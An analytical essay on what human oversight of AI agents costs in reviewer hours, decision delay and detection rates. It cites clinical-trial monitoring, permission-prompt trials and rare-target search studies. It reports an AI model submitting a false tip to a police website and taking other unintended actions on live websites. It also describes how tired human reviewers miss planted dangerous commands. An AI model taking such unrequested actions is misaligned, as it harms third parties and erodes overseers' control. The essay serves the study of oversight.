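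*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight review activities by how much time they took. Writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written code (average rank 6.06) than for human-written code (5.25). Reviewers seem to divide their time differently when the author is an AI, but the ranking doesn't measure how many hours they spend in total.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents to study how organisations check the agents they use. Of the responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use. The best-known result is that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the 74% is 23 people, and sampling error alone could put the true share between about 57% and 86%. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by another AI model,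 so the 74% used human evaluation but did not necessarily depend on it primarily.

Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in. If a person stepped in every 10 steps at the example firm, each 50-action task would need a person five times, or 50,000 times a day across all tasks. At one minute each, that would take 833 hours, 25 times as long as the firm's 200 reviews take. In many of the surveyed systems, though, the person stepping in may be a user giving the next instruction as part of their own job. The study didn't measure how long these interventions took. Interviewed teams that wanted to show a productivity gain commonly compared total time to completion, which is elapsed time.

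*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed survey figures in hours. It covers 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on computers. On average, they reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting".

| Activity | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI background information | 2.3 |
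| Supervising its outputs | 2.2 |
| Debugging | 1.7 |
| Other, such as cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 |

Only the 2.2 hours of supervision clearly count as review. Some of the debugging may also count, since a review can end in a correction, but the total would be at most 3.9 hours. Giving the AI background information doesn't count, because it happens before there is any work to check. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), the press release for the survey, gives only the 6.4-hour total. Using that figure would overstate review time by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9.

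The hours are also the workers' own estimates, and the sample leans towards heavy AI users and the technology sector. Glean, whose institute ran the survey, sells AI tools that draw on a company's information, so it benefits if employers believe supplying this information by hand is expensive. Gallup, a polling company, found less disruption. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that people who use AI often say searching and writing now take up less of their time, but most of them find their work as mentally demanding as before.

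### What checking costs in clinical trials

Medical researchers have been estimating the cost of human checks for much longer. In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy data from patients' medical records into the trial's forms. A monitor then visits the hospital to compare the two. This is called source data verification. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a literature review, cites estimates that verification accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost and 46% of monitors' time on site.

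Monitoring clinical trials has been expensive partly because monitors often checked everything. *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* describes a Japanese study in which monitors who verified only part of the data spent 30% less time on site than those who verified all of it. Another study it cites found that extensive on-site monitoring used more than twice the resources of monitoring focused on the main risks.

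*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* calculates cost much as the example firm would. The trial had 533 patients at 75 hospitals. Its researchers assumed that verifying the main outcome, how long patients survived, would take 2 hours per patient, or 1,066 hours in all. At a monitor's salary plus £100 a week in expenses, that came to £21,412. Checking deaths against national records from a central office cost about £2,023, less than a tenth as much. Either method could cover every patient, so the review share was the same.

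The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 2 hours. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, timed the work in a different cancer trial and found that it took a mean of 51 minutes per patient. At that rate, 533 patients would take 453 hours, not 1,066. The two trials checked different data, so neither figure is wrong, but an unmeasured review time can change a budget substantially. Lane and colleagues also recorded travel and accommodation, which a count of minutes would leave out, and found that reviewers needed specialist knowledge to interpret the records.

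The price of an hour also depends on the reviewer's expertise, as with the senior and contract lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study. Firms that review AI work may face a similar gap in pay if only their most experienced staff can judge the hardest tasks.

### Do hours vary too much to be useful?

One objection to counting hours is that they depend on who does the reviewing and with what tools, and the evidence supports this. At Meta, changing what appeared on the screen altered review times. At the orthopaedic practice, editing an AI draft took an average of 66 seconds in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. Hours measured with one team may be a poor guide to how long another team would take.

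But a firm with a slower team has to pay for the extra time. If novices took 20 minutes over each of the example firm's reviews, the firm would need 14 novices, and the review share would still be 2%. This variation is a reason to report, along with the hours, who the reviewers were and what tools they used, and to check a figure from one firm before applying it to another.

A second objection is that hours are hard to record, and attempts to record them can fail. The primary care study was meant to compare its AI-drafted notes with ordinary ones, but it had to discard more than 80% of the recordings from ordinary consultations, mostly because they were incomplete, so it used an estimate based partly on earlier research. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* had no cost data from before May 2012, when the research unit it describes installed an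 electronic system for managing its resources.

Once that system was running, though, the unit's records showed that monitors had spent 4,320 hours on 33 projects and recorded 2,401 problems. Each problem found took an average of 1.8 hours and cost $166 in wages, which could not have been calculated from the share of records checked. For AI work, much of the recording can be automatic, since reviewers usually work on a screen. Meta's review software already logs how long a reviewer spends on the page.

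A firm that finds even this too costly can time a sample. With the skewed review times described above, timing one day's 200 reviews would give a mean of 10 minutes, give or take about 3 minutes, which implies 5 to 9 reviewers. Timing a week's 1,000 reviews would narrow the range to 6 to 8.

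## What does waiting for a human decision cost?

A firm can have enough reviewers to handle all its reviews and still keep tasks waiting, because tasks don't arrive at a steady pace. A reviewer with nothing to do at 10 a.m. can't use that time on the four tasks that arrive together at 11.

### Why tasks wait when there are enough reviewers

Suppose one of the example firm's reviewers handles a queue alone. Reviews take 10 minutes on average, so the reviewer can finish 6 an hour. If 4.8 tasks arrive in an average hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. For a simple queue of this kind,

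mean decision delay = 1 / (μ − λ),

where μ is the number of reviews the reviewer can finish in an hour and λ is the number of tasks that arrive. Here the delay is 1 / (6 − 4.8) hours, or 50 minutes, of which 10 minutes is the review itself. If arrivals rise to 5.7 an hour, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the mean delay is 1 / (6 − 5.7) hours, or 200 minutes. The number of tasks has risen by 19% and the delay has quadrupled, though each review still takes 10 minutes.

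The formula assumes that tasks arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the reviewer takes them in order without breaks. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average delay. When the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, a queue that starts empty needs hundreds of hours of reviewing to reach that average, so a firm that regularly clears its backlog would see shorter delays. Delays will be longer if agents send their work in bursts.

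The spread of review times matters as much as how busy the reviewer is. A more general formula allows for any spread:

mean decision delay = s + λ × q / (2 × (1 − ρ)),

where s is the mean review time, q is the mean of the squared review times, ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and λ now counts arrivals per minute. Squaring gives long reviews extra weight, because everything behind them has to wait. The table applies the formula to three sets of reviews that all average 10 minutes.

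| Review times | Mean delay at 80% busy | Mean delay at 95% busy |
|---|---|---|
| All take 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Exponential distribution | 50 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 95% take 5 minutes, 5% take 105 | 125 minutes | 556 minutes |

The last row uses the skewed review times from the discussion of reviewer hours. A firm with these review times needs as many reviewer hours as one whose reviews all take 10 minutes, but its tasks wait about five times as long for a decision.

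Tasks can get through review much faster when reviewers share a queue than when each has their own. Suppose the firm's 200 daily tasks arrive at random during the five hours when its seven reviewers are working, and review times are exponentially distributed. The reviewers are busy 95% of the time. The mean delay is 210 minutes with separate queues, but 36 minutes if whoever is free takes the next task from a shared queue. Adding an eighth reviewer to the shared queue would cut the delay to 14 minutes. But a shared queue works only if any reviewer can judge any task. If only one of the seven understands the payment software, changes to that software still wait for that person.

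Agents can also work while the reviewers are asleep. If the 200 tasks arrive evenly around the clock and all seven people review during the same five hours, the mean delay is more than 9 hours. Most of that is time when nobody is on duty, and much of the rest is spent clearing the overnight backlog. Staggering the shifts would shorten the wait without adding reviewer hours.

### Why the mean is not enough

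The mean review time is enough to calculate reviewer hours, because the firm pays for the total. But delay affects each task separately, and the longest delays often do the most damage. A firm should therefore also report the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of decisions arrive. In the one-reviewer queue, this is about three times the mean time to a decision. It is 2.5 hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 10 hours at 95%.

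If each task needs a decision within four hours, the reviewer who is busy 80% of the time misses the deadline on 0.8% of tasks, and the one who is busy 95% of the time misses it on 30%. These rates are hard to guess from the mean times of 50 and 200 minutes, which are both under four hours.

Two queues can also have the same mean delay but very different longest delays. If the reviewer always opened the newest task first, the mean would stay at 50 or 200 minutes, but some older tasks would wait far longer, and a firm that tracked only the mean would miss this.

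### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied a company where agents do much of the work and people struggle to keep up. They used Anthropic's employment and hiring records, logs of AI use, measures of output for different jobs, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviews with 17 employees. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains how the researchers defined each measure.

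By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. Agent hours cover only sessions that an employee started and steered, and they exclude any wait of more than 30 minutes. The study counts each agent's hours separately, so three agents working at the same time for an hour count as three hours. It estimates employee hours by multiplying the number of staff by an assumed 40-hour week. If employees worked 50 hours, the six-to-one ratio would fall to 4.8 to 1.

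The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted the agents' output into words, at 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a language model produces), and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results for several departments.

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
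|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Reading all of the agents' output would take non-technical employees as a whole about half the work week. These hours are hypothetical, since nobody timed anyone reading. The true time would be lower if much of the output is drafts that the agents later replace, and higher if checking code takes longer than reading prose. But no plausible correction would let an engineer read everything, because output arrives more than ten times faster than one person can read it. The queue would grow without limit, so engineers have to leave most of the output unread or find something else to check it.

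Many have responded with "meta-work", the study's term for managing agents instead of doing the task itself. Examples include writing instructions for agents, planning and reviewing the work of several agents, and building dashboards to monitor them. One engineer set up an agent to sort requests from other agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An automated classifier produced these figures from 2,000 one-line chat summaries.

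The 22% is a share of sessions, and a session that took two minutes to set up counts as much as one that took all afternoon. It therefore doesn't support the claim in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. Still, some meta-work is plainly a cost of oversight. An engineer who spends a day building a dashboard so that colleagues can answer agents faster has reduced the decision delay, but a count of reviewer hours won't include that day.

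### What the 80% figure means

The study's best-known result is that agents spend about 80% of the time waiting for people. The text of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80% as a share of the elapsed time in sessions, but the news article's one-line description calls it a share of session delays.

The 80% figure is a share of session time, not of delays. PyTorchKR's summary gives it as a share of interactive session time, and 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, specifies sessions with several rounds of exchange. That account adds that the sessions are waiting for people, and that employees aren't idle for 80% of the day. In a ten-hour session, 80% of the session time is eight hours, whereas 80% of the delays would be only 48 minutes if the delays totalled one hour.

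The figure for waiting for input can't be converted into a decision delay, because it includes waiting for a new instruction or an answer to a question as well as waiting for a review.

The 80% may also include overnight waiting. The 30-minute limit applies to the count of agent hours. If the 80% has no such limit, a few questions left unanswered overnight could account for most of it. Suppose an agent works for four hours during the day and waits another hour for answers, or 20% of the session. At 6 p.m. it asks one more question, and its user replies at 9 a.m. The agent has now waited for 16 hours of a 20-hour session, or 80%.

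An idle agent may also cost very little. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a person's attention. With perfect timing, one person can keep six agents going, and each waits for input 17% of the time. If the same person starts 30 agents, each gets 2 minutes of attention an hour and waits 83% of the time. In both cases, the person answers 30 requests an hour and the agents do a combined five hours of work in that time, so the extra 24 agents increase the share of time spent waiting without getting more work done.

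Hochstein makes the related criticism that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The study's other results suggest that the waiting did not prevent large gains in output. Code changes per engineer in 2026 reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The researchers also followed 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who had not, and found that adopters produced much more code after they started using them. Agent-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reversed.

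None of this measures how much more the engineers would have produced with faster answers. The researchers caution that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026). They also note that engineers did not adopt agents at random. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because Anthropic did not publish the data. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, as Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon. Anthropic also sells the agents, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that people hold them back.

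### When lost time is expensive

With blocking review, a delay slows the agent most when later work depends on the decision. Suppose one of the example firm's 50-action tasks needs approval after every 10 actions, and the agent can't continue until it gets an answer. The reviewers spend 50 minutes on the five approvals however long the delay is, but the approvals add 4 hours and 10 minutes to the task if the mean delay is 50 minutes, and 16 hours and 40 minutes if it is 200 minutes.

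Agents that stop less often spend less time waiting. In an earlier study of its own engineers, Anthropic (2025) found that the number of actions its coding agent completed before needing human input had risen from about 10 to about 20 in six months. An agent that needed approval every 20 actions would stop only two or three times during the example task, but each approval would cover more work and might take longer.

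Agents still spend time waiting when no people are involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which agents, managed by another agent, built 11 features of a phone app. The model was working for 26% of the 14.6 hours. Some of the rest went on software tests and other tools. The agents built one feature at a time, so any time saved on one let the next start sooner. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. This was one developer's project, but it shows why a low share of working time can't be blamed on people without a record of what the agent was waiting for.

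Delay also does the most harm to urgent work, and a firm can shorten that delay without extra reviewer time by having urgent tasks reviewed first. Suppose 10% of the tasks are urgent for the reviewer who is busy 95% of the time. If the reviewer always takes urgent tasks next, without interrupting a review already under way, the mean delay for those tasks falls from 200 minutes to about 20. The mean for the other tasks rises to about 220.

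A priority queue works only if someone can tell which tasks are urgent. An engineer in the Anthropic study compared agents to children who ask for help with the same alarm whether they need a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. If agents mark every request as urgent, the priority queue becomes an ordinary queue and the mean delay returns to 200 minutes.

Waiting does little harm when an agent has other useful work to do, or when nobody needs the result yet. If the example firm has plenty of independent tasks, a steady delay of 200 minutes makes each one finish later but doesn't reduce the number finished each day. The number of unfinished tasks rises, since on average it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the delay. With one reviewer, it is 4 tasks when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 19 at 95%. Having more unfinished tasks can become a problem if they affect each other,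 as when two agents are changing the same file.

Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, recommends answering questions that block an agent as soon as they arrive, and reading finished work in batches once or twice a day. The post advertises software for managing agents' requests, but the advice makes sense without it. Batching saves reviewers from switching between jobs, and the delay matters little if the finished work is harmless and nobody needs it before the next batch.

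A firm can also work out whether a shorter wait is worth paying for. At the example firm, an eighth reviewer would cut the mean delay from 36 minutes to 14, saving about 73 hours of waiting across 200 tasks. If the firm pays for an 8-hour shift, each paid hour removes about 9 hours of waiting, so hiring the reviewer is worthwhile if delaying a task by an hour costs the firm more than about a ninth of the reviewer's hourly pay. Holding up a customer payment might easily cost that much, but delaying a draft report due next week probably wouldn't.

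### When delay lets harm continue

With after-the-fact review, a slow decision reduces safety rather than useful work, because harm can continue in the meantime. Suppose an agent misreads a policy and starts paying 12 wrong refunds an hour. If the first one goes straight to a reviewer and the decision takes 50 minutes, the agent pays about 10 wrong refunds in that time. If the decision takes 200 minutes, it pays 40. If the case waits overnight, as in the earlier example where the delay was 17 hours and 10 minutes, it pays 206. The review itself takes 10 minutes in every case.

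Harm doesn't always grow steadily with time. For an irreversible action such as leaking confidential records, cutting the review delay from a day to an hour helps much less than holding the action until someone approves it.

Decision delay is also only part of the time during which harm can continue. That time starts with the harmful action and ends when someone stops or repairs the harm, so it includes the time before anyone selects the work for review and the time needed to fix the harm after the decision.

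That delay can last months, as a case at Anthropic shows. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had ended up in spam, which may have limited the harm, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

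The company disclosed the case in October along with other unintended actions on real websites. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it called the impact minimal and announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents another false tip from the same source without requiring human review, but it also rules out tests that need the live internet.

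The two months include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Faster review could have shortened only the first part. If a person needed 10 minutes to recognise the tip as false, a record of reviewer hours would include those 10 minutes but not the two months (about 1,440 hours) that the problem lasted.

Exposures this long can happen even when the review queue is short. Suppose a fault at the example firm affects one task a day, and the firm reviews a random 2% of its tasks. The firm will take 50 days on average to review an affected task, with a 5% chance of taking more than 148 days. Both figures assume that the reviewer notices the fault the first time. Hiring enough people to decide every case within minutes would barely change these figures, because nearly all the delay comes before an affected task is sent for review. A monitor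 that reliably put the faulty task among the day's 200 reviews would cut the average from 50 days to one or less.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how well people oversee AI agents, including their ability to intervene in what the agents do. For after-the-fact review, a measure of that ability would have to count the delay from when the action takes effect. If it counted from when the work was sent for review, the example firm could report a delay of 36 minutes for a fault that had gone unnoticed for 50 days.

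## How much does a human review catch?

The share of tasks reviewed, reviewer hours and decision delay measure what oversight uses, not how much harm it prevents. Suppose one of the example firm's reviewers spends an hour reading six tasks closely, while another spends an hour approving six without paying attention. Both have reviewed six tasks in an hour, and the firm pays them the same. If one task in each batch is harmful, only the first reviewer has much chance of stopping it.

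Reviewers differ in their detection rate, which is the share of the bad items they review that they notice. Review stops a harmful task only if the firm selects the task for review and the reviewer then notices the harm, so the chance of stopping it is the chance of selection multiplied by the detection rate. If a monitor gets 90% of harmful tasks into the day's 200 reviews, reviewers who notice half of those stop 45% of all harmful tasks, while reviewers who notice a tenth stop 9% in the same number of hours.

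A firm can't work out the detection rate from its ordinary records, because a harmful task that a reviewer missed looks like a safe one the reviewer approved. Researchers usually measure the rate by planting items they know are bad.

### Anthropic's trial of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people's answers to these prompts with an automated check that can replace them.

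Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the command did no harm.

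The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 commands that the automated check had allowed. In this test, using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop reflects who they were rather than fatigue.

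Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure comes from ordinary use, not from the trial, and it isn't evidence of carelessness by itself, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more telling, though they may reject a plan just because they would prefer a different one.

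The trial had more than a thousand testers, so chance can't explain the low detection rate. But it measured quick answers to prompts that interrupted other work, not what a trained reviewer would notice with ten minutes, the relevant records and no other work to do. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the trial, and a check that blocked every command would have had a 100% detection rate. Anthropic also sells the product whose new default these results support. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

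### Why approval rates vary so much

Reviewers catch much more in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people with no software background to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of these and took 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions.

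The rate depended heavily on the action. About 79% of participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport. Some people probably noticed that nobody had asked for the call but allowed it because they didn't mind, so 59.6% isn't purely a detection rate. Yan's participants also read descriptions in plain language and had no other work to finish, unlike the testers in Anthropic's trial.

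Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A few reports involved both problems. A prompt may show the name of a script but not its contents, so even a careful reader can't tell from the prompt what the script will do.

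People who carefully check an agent's finished work may still pay little attention to the actions they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. A firm that took these approvals as proof that the agent is reliable might cut its review for the wrong reason.

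Expertise and extra time don't guarantee a high detection rate either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials that gave peer reviewers scientific papers with deliberate errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. The 25 auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had AI assistance and 90 minutes per project, but they did little better than chance at telling which research projects had been tampered with, and fully identified 17% of the planted flaws. These are hard tasks, and reviewers of refunds or short code changes may do much better. But Chatrath and colleagues assumed the 90% success rate for reviewers in READY, so a firm would need to measure it before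 relying on it.

### Why people miss rare problems

Bad items are common in most of these tests. In Yan's experiment they made up 39% of the actions, whereas a firm might see one in a thousand. People tend to miss more when there is less to find, so the detection rates may be higher than reviewers would achieve in ordinary work.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which people searched for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

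Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the key for "absent". They ran a similar test with 20 adults and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, people who could make corrections missed 10% of the targets, and the others missed 31%. The researchers concluded that rarity has no effect once people can correct their mistakes. But each group had only ten people, and those who could make corrections missed a smaller share of common targets (4%), so rarity may still have a smaller effect.

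They also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in the experiment took less than 3 seconds per image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six of them later read the same scans in a single session, so that half of all the scans they saw showed cancer, and missed 12%. The session differed from ordinary work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, the effect seems to apply to radiologists too.

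Detection can fall further when a particular kind of problem almost never appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials of a search task. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items in 92% of cases when those items appeared more than 1% of the time, but in 27% of cases when they appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

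Researchers still disagree about why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Having a second person search helped in some studies but not in others, and it doubles the labour. Becker and colleagues had more success mixing 50 images with known targets into 250 ordinary ones and telling people afterwards where those targets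 were. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images, with few false alarms. However, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, and people had to look at 20% more images.

All of these experiments involve searching images. Reviewing an agent's work takes more reading and reasoning, so the effects may differ in size. A good monitor raises the share of bad items among the tasks reviewers see. If the effects go in the same direction, this also makes reviewers more likely to notice each bad item.

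### Fatigue as a cost

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. Let ℓ be the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C the number they can handle before tiring. Then

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer catches everything up to request C, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

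Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. One person labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An AI model scored the actions for risk, and Turan varied how many of the riskiest went to the simulated reviewer. With C at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, because the reviewer was exhausted for much of the list.

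This is a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan also measured how often reviewers disagree about what is risky, using AI models playing three different characters in place of people. As the paper acknowledges, the finding that more review can reduce safety follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The simulation also assumes that reviewers start out perfect and don't recover with rest. Turan calls for a study that measures the decline in real reviewers. Anthropic's trial, published two months later, provides two rough points on such a curve, 17% and 5%, and even the 17% is far below the simulation's starting point.

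Fatigue makes the later reviews in a shift less useful than the earlier ones, though the firm pays the same for them. Suppose the example firm's reviewers notice 60% of bad items in the first half of a shift and 30% in the second. They then catch half as many per hour in the second half, a difference that a record of reviewer hours would not show. Breaks to reduce fatigue also reduce reviewing time. If they take up a tenth of that time, the reviewers catch more in total only if their detection rate rises by more than a ninth, say from 45% to above 50%.

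Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a slower decline in which "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, people get less practice at it and follow it less closely, so they become worse at recognising the unusual failures they are there to catch. The argument builds on the irony of automation, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to sound confident.

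This is a position paper with no new experiment, so it can't show how quickly detection rates fall. The authors consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Long-term records of detection rates would help settle the disagreement.

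Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, sharing long jobs across shifts and having reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. All of these use paid time that a count of active review hours would leave out. If each of the example firm's seven reviewers did an hour of unaided work a week, that would add 7 hours to about 167 hours of reviewing, or about 4%. They also suggest checking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, which may mean attention is slipping. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure.

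### What one catch costs

A firm can combine reviewer time and detection in a single figure. If it carries out n reviews of t minutes each, a share p of the reviewed items is bad, and reviewers notice a share d of the bad ones, then it spends n × t minutes and makes n × p × d catches. Dividing the minutes by the catches gives

cost per catch = t / (p × d),

or minutes per review ÷ (share of reviewed items that are bad × detection rate).

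If each review takes 10 minutes, 1 item in 1,000 is bad, and reviewers notice half of the bad items, one catch takes 10 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 20,000 minutes of review, or about 333 hours. The example firm spends 33 hours and 20 minutes a day on review, so it would average one catch every ten days. For each bad item it caught, it would miss another among the tasks it reviewed. If reviewers noticed 27% of bad items, the detection rate for very rare items in the search game, one catch would take 617 hours.

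The share of bad items usually has the largest effect on how much reviewer time each catch takes. In Yan's experiment, people spent about 8 seconds on each decision and 34 seconds for each out-of-scope action they blocked. If only 1 action in 1,000 had been out of scope, each block would have taken 3.7 hours at the same speed and accuracy. A monitor can reduce that time. If the tasks it picks for the example firm contain 1 bad item in 50 and reviewers notice 70% of them, a catch takes about 12 hours at 10 minutes a review. Even if these suspicious tasks take 40 minutes each to review, a catch takes 48 hours, still far below 333.

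The formula leaves out false alarms. Yan's participants also refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required. If the example firm's reviewers wrongly rejected acceptable tasks at the same rate, in the 333-hour case they would reject about 118 acceptable tasks for every bad one they caught. Someone would have to redo those tasks or appeal the rejections.

A low cost per catch can also come from careless reviewing. *Counting the Bandages* models reviewing as a search with diminishing returns, in which the chance of finding a defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find one. The table keeps the rate of bad items at 1 in 1,000 and sets κ so that a 10-minute review catches half of them.

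| Minutes per review | Detection rate | Hours per catch | Bad items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 285 | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 333 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 444 | 25% |

The 5-minute review takes the least reviewer time per catch but misses the most. In practice, very short reviews would do worse than this, since reviewers need time to learn the background before they can find anything. Even so, a firm that only minimised time per catch could end up with reviews that are too shallow, because it would ignore whether the extra catches from a longer review are worth the extra time. Going from 10 minutes to 20 takes 667 more hours of review for each additional catch, which may be worthwhile if a missed item would expose thousands of customers' records, but not if it would only cause a punctuation error.

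### Returns other than catches

Even 333 hours of review may be worthwhile, because review can be useful when it catches nothing. People who give agents instructions may take more care if they know that someone might check the result. Review can deter the agents themselves only if they take into account the chance of being caught, which a firm shouldn't assume. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall, so observing reviewers can at least make them more careful.

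If deterrence works, it makes the cost per catch look worse. Suppose the example firm's reviews lead staff to write better instructions, and bad tasks fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The cost per catch doubles to 667 hours, even though the firm is safer and its reviewers still catch the same share of bad tasks.

A reviewer who finds a fault may also be able to fix its cause, which prevents many later failures. If the fault would have affected one task a day for another 50 days, counting a single catch greatly understates the benefit. Reviewers also learn from reviewing. Becker and colleagues note that many countries require airports to project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, both to train screeners and to monitor their performance. But learning depends on the quality of the reviews, and an agent trained on careless approvals may learn the wrong lessons.

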